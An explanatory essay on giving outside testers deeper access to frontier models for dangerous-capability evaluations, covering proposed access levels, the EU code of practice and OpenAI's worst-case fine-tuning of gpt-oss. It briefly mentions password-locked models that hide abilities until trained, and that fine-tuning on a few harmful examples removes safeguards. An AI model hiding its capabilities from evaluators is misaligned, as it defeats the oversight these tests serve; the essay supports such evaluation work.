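Before releasing a model, developers often ask outside experts to test it for dangerous abilities. Testers with only text access may miss an ability that someone with the weights could later bring out by training, as researchers did with the password-locked models.

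One of the main arguments for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is that queries can prove a failure exists by producing an example, but no limited number of them can prove that it doesn't. The paper also cites experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safeguards. It points out that this matters for any model whose weights may leak, whose developer plans to publish them, or whose provider sells fine-tuning. If customers can reach a model only through text, testing it with the same access comes closer to measuring the real risk, though customers have more time than testers and may build better scaffolds.

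Casper and colleagues propose giving testers "de facto white-box access", which would let them run any analysis or training on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model. Testers could develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the real one. They could also work at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site. Designing a safe interface is still an open problem, because some results, such as the products of weights and activations, could let a tester reconstruct part of the model.

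*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns these ideas into three access levels. The levels also cover how much the developer tells testers about its training data, safeguards and own test results. Each level corresponds to a standard in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

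| Level | Access to the model | Time for testing | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text access, including to a version without refusal training; visible reasoning; safety classifiers that testers can switch off | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | AL1, plus unfiltered fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a choice of sampling methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
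| AL3 | AL2, plus activations, gradients, all logits and training with the tester's own loss function | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the code using their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently. They think companies could offer AL2 now with little security risk, but they found no case of outside testers getting AL3 access to a closed model. Outside testers often got less than even AL1 access. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had no more than a week.

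AL2 would let testers try supervised fine-tuning, and AL3 would add steering and most forms of reinforcement learning. Neither level would let them merge the model with others or rearrange its layers, so the developer would have to run those tests itself.

OpenAI ran a worst-case test before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might, and compared the result with other models. The tuned version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had not rated as highly dangerous in either field. In biology, it did slightly better than existing open models, but not by enough to change OpenAI's decision to publish.

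Testing the fine-tuned model is more informative than testing the untouched one because it estimates what users could do after release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the test covered only two fields. The comparison with o3 shows that gpt-oss was weaker than a model OpenAI already considered acceptable, so the comparison is only as reliable as OpenAI's assessment of o3. An attacker might also have better training data or more time than OpenAI had.

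Enhancement methods keep improving after a model's release. For example, OpenAI's test in August 2025 could not have included TTT-Discover, which appeared in 2026 and trains gpt-oss-120b while it searches for a solution. OpenAI can't recall the weights if a later method proves dangerous.
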